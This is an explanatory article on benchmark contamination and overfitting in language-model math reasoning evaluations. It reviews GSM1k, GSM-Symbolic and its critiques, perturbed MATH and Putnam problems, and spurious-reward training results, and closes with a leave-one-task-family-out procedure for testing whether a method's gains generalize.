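Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop does not mean that a model can only recite. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that its developer kept the benchmark out of only that model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones.

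GSM1k may no longer be a clean test, because newer models may have been trained on it. The researchers kept it private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025. An evaluator who wants the same kind of evidence today should write a few hundred new problems, check them as carefully as GSM1k's were checked, and run both the method and the baseline on them.

### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

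Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. This gave them 50 versions of the same 100-question test, which they ran on 25 models.

Scores varied between versions of the questions, by around 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation and hypothesized that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

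Critics dispute almost every step from these results to that conclusion. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that the variation in scores is unsurprising. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the new versions. If it had an independent 82.1% chance of solving each question, the standard deviation on a 100-question test would be 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 tests would typically differ by about 17 points, slightly more than the observed gap.

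Ivanova and colleagues also found that the new questions could be harder. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues used as their example, the original total was 62 toys, but the new totals ranged from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues used a separate test of addition to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the originals and 82.1% of the time with the larger ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. However, the estimated difference for Llama 3 8B was only 0.8 points, and the analysis covers just one template.

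Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, extended the criticism to the full dataset. They confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers overall, then reran 20 of the open models, treating each question and its 50 variants as a group in the analysis. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, and four of those changes were no longer significant after they accounted for the size of the numbers.

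The causes also seemed to differ between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote Python code and left the calculation to the computer, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused the drop. Gemma 2 9B's and Mathstral 7B's scores dropped only with the standard GSM8K prompt, and larger numbers did not explain the drops. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for these two drops except patterns learned from training data.

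This reanalysis weakens the original claim but doesn't show that the other 12 models had no drop. With only 100 original questions, a real loss of two or three points could easily go undetected. The lower scores of 21 of the 25 models on the variants are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model's score would drop.

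### Irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* tested models on math problems with an added detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such details lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%.

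*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original questions were never released, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added detail was irrelevant and approved only 117 of the questions. One rejected detail was that a shop had sold the same item for €12 the month before, which leaves two possible prices. On the approved questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which could be chance.

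The rerun is good evidence that many of the failures came from ambiguous questions, but a model chose which details counted as irrelevant, so it may have kept the ones that models easily ignore. When Opus did the checking instead, its decisions agreed only modestly with the first model's, though the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either set of questions. The kiwi question also seems clear enough, because small kiwis still count as kiwis.

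Newer models seem much less sensitive to changes in simple problems. *VeRA* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on GSM8K and found fewer problems that both models missed among newly generated variants than among the originals. The 2024 results are therefore out of date as a description of current models, though a method for small models may still need this kind of check.

### Chained questions

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) joins GSM8K questions in pairs, with the answer to the first, X, used in the second. In one pair, X is the number of female unicorns in the Scottish Highlands. A third of the world's 27 unicorns live there, and two thirds of those are female, so X = 6. In the second question, Peter's locker has a volume of X cubic inches. That is a quarter of the volume of Zack's locker, which is half the volume of Timothy's. Timothy's locker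 is therefore 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 cubic inches.

If a model solves 90% of the first questions in the pairs and 90% of the second questions, it should solve about 81% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.9). GPT-4o scored 1.1 points below its expected score, GPT-4o mini 14.2 points below, and Gemma 2 9B 37.3 points below. Memorization was probably not the main reason for these gaps, because changing a number in the second questions made little difference to most models' scores when those questions were asked alone. The models did worse when another question came first.

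The study also shows how a training method can become fitted to a benchmark. Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B to imitate solutions to the GSM8K training problems. For the first 100 steps, accuracy rose on both GSM8K and the chained pairs. By step 400, it had risen further on GSM8K but fallen on the pairs. This happened whether people or the model itself had written the solutions. A researcher who measured only GSM8K accuracy would have concluded that the extra training helped.

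They found a similar pattern when they compared raw models with versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on chained pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +14.1 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | +25.1 | +12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +22.8 | +4.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +15.2 | +17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | +8.6 | +19.0 |

Accuracy should normally rise more on pairs than on single questions. If accuracy on single questions rises from 60% to 80%, a gain of 20 points, expected accuracy on pairs rises from 36% to 64%, a gain of 28 points. The small models' gains on pairs were therefore far lower than expected, and much of what they learned seems to have been specific to single GSM8K questions.

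### Altered MATH and competition problems

In *ReasonAgain*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write a Python program for each of 1,121 GSM8K and 268 MATH problems. They put new numbers into the problems and used the programs to calculate the new answers. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 75.7% on GSM8K and from 84.3% to 50.8% on MATH.

Some of this fall came from faulty questions. People checked 100 questions from each benchmark and found errors in 8 from GSM8K and 17 from MATH, such as quantities that had become negative. If a correct solver always lost the point on a faulty question, these errors would account for about 7 of the 18 points GPT-4o lost on GSM8K and 14 of the 34 it lost on MATH.

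Yu and colleagues tested each model with and without step-by-step prompting, so the same results can show whether a method's gain persists. The table gives the gain from step-by-step prompting in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | MATH, original | MATH, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +66.7 | +62.6 | +50.6 | +29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +21.6 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +5.8 |
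| GPT-4o | +27.2 | +22.8 | +26.5 | +13.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +9.3 | +8.5 | −11.3 | −3.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored only 54.8% on the original GSM8K questions with steps, so its results probably reflect problems with reading its answers. For the other models, the gain from steps on GSM8K mostly remained even though their accuracy fell by 10 to 19 points. On MATH, the gain shrank by about half for GPT-4o and by 40% for Llama. Reporting only the fall in accuracy would hide this difference.

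Changing the form of a problem can also lower a model's accuracy. *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models* replaced numbers with Greek letters and stated what each letter stood for. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 82.5%, but the test had only 40 questions, so it got 33 right instead of 39.

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) tested changes to a problem's notation separately from changes to its mathematics. It used 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a very hard competition for American and Canadian university students. One set of variants only renamed the variables, sometimes using misleading words or random letters, while another rewrote the problem so that the same general plan led to a different answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.4% on the originals, 72.9% with random letters as variable names and 63.5% on the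 rewritten problems.

Across 18 models, rewriting lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points. But a rewritten problem can be harder than the original even when the same plan solves both. One original problem asks for the best shape of a buoy made from a cylinder with an equal cone at each end, and the best ratio of the cylinder's height to its radius is (2/5)√5. The rewritten version has only one cone, half as tall as the cylinder, and the best ratio *x* is the solution of 15*x*³ − 32*x*² + 96*x* − 128 = 0, which is about 1.552 and much more awkward to find.

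Hao and colleagues therefore had a language model compare the difficulty of each pair without seeing any test results. It judged 487 rewritten problems harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On those 537, scores fell by an average of only 3.4 points, though 17 of the 18 models still did worse. Greater difficulty probably explains much of the original 10-point drop, but not all of it.

Newer models still have this weakness on hard problems. On a sample of the Putnam problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 32.9% when the problems were rewritten. The comparison covers just 76 problems and does not adjust for difficulty. Hao and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark of AIME problems with 13 kinds of textual change, which left leading models largely unaffected. The two results are compatible because changing a problem's text does not change its mathematics.

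### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In 2025 researchers found that some gains on MATH-500 did not depend on telling the model which answers were right. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* credits Shao and colleagues with first showing this. They used reinforcement learning to train models such as Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics version of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 model, and accuracy rose substantially even when the rewards were random or incorrect.

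*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses three such rewards:

- **Random:** each attempt has a 50% chance of a reward, whatever its answer.
- **Inverted:** wrong answers earn a reward and right answers do not.
- **Majority-incorrect:** an attempt earns a reward if it matches a wrong answer that the model itself gives most often.

Suppose again that 4 of a model's 16 attempts at a problem are right. With random rewards, about 2 of the 4 right attempts and 6 of the 12 wrong ones earn a reward, so training favors neither group on average. With inverted rewards, each wrong attempt earns 1 and each right one earns 0, for an average of 0.75, so training makes wrong attempts more likely and right ones less likely. If accuracy on MATH-500 still rises, the model cannot have learned from the rewards which solutions work.

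*Reasoning or Memorization?* identifies contamination as the cause. Its evidence includes a completion test, in which a model sees the first part of a question and has to continue it. A model can't reliably guess the exact numbers in the rest of an unfamiliar problem, so one that reproduces them has almost certainly seen the question before. Some Qwen models could do this for MATH-500 questions.

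*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) agrees that memorization is involved and looks for the parts of the model responsible for it. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain, since a model can also improve on a question it has never seen.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation. When training limits the size of each update, random rewards mainly change how strongly the model prefers its most likely words. If the model's most likely answer is usually right, this could raise accuracy much as lowering the temperature does. The paper treats its training data as uncontaminated because none of its datasets is listed as a source for Qwen2.5-Math. Even if that is true, the model may have memorized the test questions.

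Under either explanation, a gain for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a new training method works. The simplest safeguard is to repeat the training with random rewards. If the proposed reward adds 20 points and a random one adds 14, only 6 points can come from the information in the proposed reward. The evaluator should also try the method on another developer's model and use test problems written after the tested model's release. Results from only Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 do not rule out memorization.

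### Why unseen test questions are not enough

Researchers usually guard against overfitting by training on one part of a benchmark and testing on another. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked how much this split reveals about overfitting. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on a benchmark's training questions, then trained another copy on the test questions.

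| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| HeadQA (health care) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Training on the test questions made almost no difference. One reason may be that this kind of training teaches little about individual answers. The two parts of each benchmark are also very similar, so a method fitted to the benchmark's form would do well on both.

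Chen and colleagues trained the same model on 2,000 problems that were close in meaning, then tested it on five groups of problems that were increasingly different from these. Its score changed by +7.25, +6.5, +5.0, +1.25 and −2.5 points. Each group had only 80 problems, so the final loss could be chance, but a smaller model's gains also declined steadily.

### Leaving out one family at a time

An evaluator can check for this kind of fitting by tuning the method without one task family and then testing it on that family. The procedure below uses four families: mathematics, general knowledge, law and planning.

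1. Divide the questions in each family into a development set and a test set.
2. Leave out law. Tune the method on the development questions from the other three families, including the prompt wording, the number of samples and any training.
3. Freeze the method. Write an extractor for the legal labels that suits both the method and the baseline, without looking at scores.
4. Return to the untuned method and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other families.
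5. Tune one more version on all four families and freeze it too.
6. Run each version once on the test questions it is meant for, along with the baseline.

GSM8K and MATH have to be held out of tuning together. If only GSM8K were held out, the method would still have been tuned on mathematics through MATH.

Suppose the method is a prompt that makes the model list relevant facts before it answers, and the researcher chooses among 12 wordings. Each test set has 1,000 questions, and each gain has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points.

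| Family tested | Gain when tuned on all four | Gain when this family was left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +8.0 | +2.5 |
| General knowledge | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| Law | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Planning | +4.0 | +3.0 |
| Average | +4.25 | +1.5 |

Tuning on a family accounts for about 65% of the average gain, or 2.75 of 4.25 points. In mathematics it accounts for 5.5 of 8 points, so the chosen wording mostly suits mathematics problems. The gain in planning hardly depends on tuning. In law, the method may have no effect or slightly lower accuracy without tuning on legal questions.

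The average in the last column has a margin of about 1.2 points, so the method probably helps a little on these four families without being tuned to them. On a fifth kind of task, the gain would probably be closer to 1.5 points than to 4.25, but this is very uncertain. The average describes the whole process of choosing a wording, because each row in the last column may come from a different prompt.

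Testing a training recipe by leaving out one task family at a time takes a training run for each family left out, plus one for the version tuned on all the families. If that is too many runs, the evaluator can leave out only the family where the method seems most likely to fail, as long as they choose it before seeing any results.

### What this procedure cannot catch

A researcher's knowledge of a task family can influence a method even when that family is left out of tuning. Someone who has read many LegalBench questions knows that most need a label and few need arithmetic, and may design the method around that before tuning starts. Someone who has followed the research on StrategyQA may do the same, because earlier papers have reported which kinds of prompt work there.

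The model's original training data may also have included the benchmarks. If it included StrategyQA, for example, leaving StrategyQA out of the tuning does not make its questions new to the model, and the evaluator still needs fresh questions to check for memorization.

Task families with different labels can also share features. A method tuned on StrategyQA may therefore do better on LegalBench's yes/no questions, and one tuned on mathematics has an advantage on the six LegalBench tasks that involve adding up claims.

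Repeating the procedure weakens it. If the method fails on law and the researcher revises it and tests it on the same questions again, the legal test set has become a development set, even if nobody trained on it. After several rounds, good results in every row may mean only that the researcher kept the version that happened to pass.

The best protection is to have someone else choose the last task family and keep it private until the method is frozen. They could write a few hundred questions of a kind the researcher has not worked on, check that people can answer them, and run the method and the baseline themselves.
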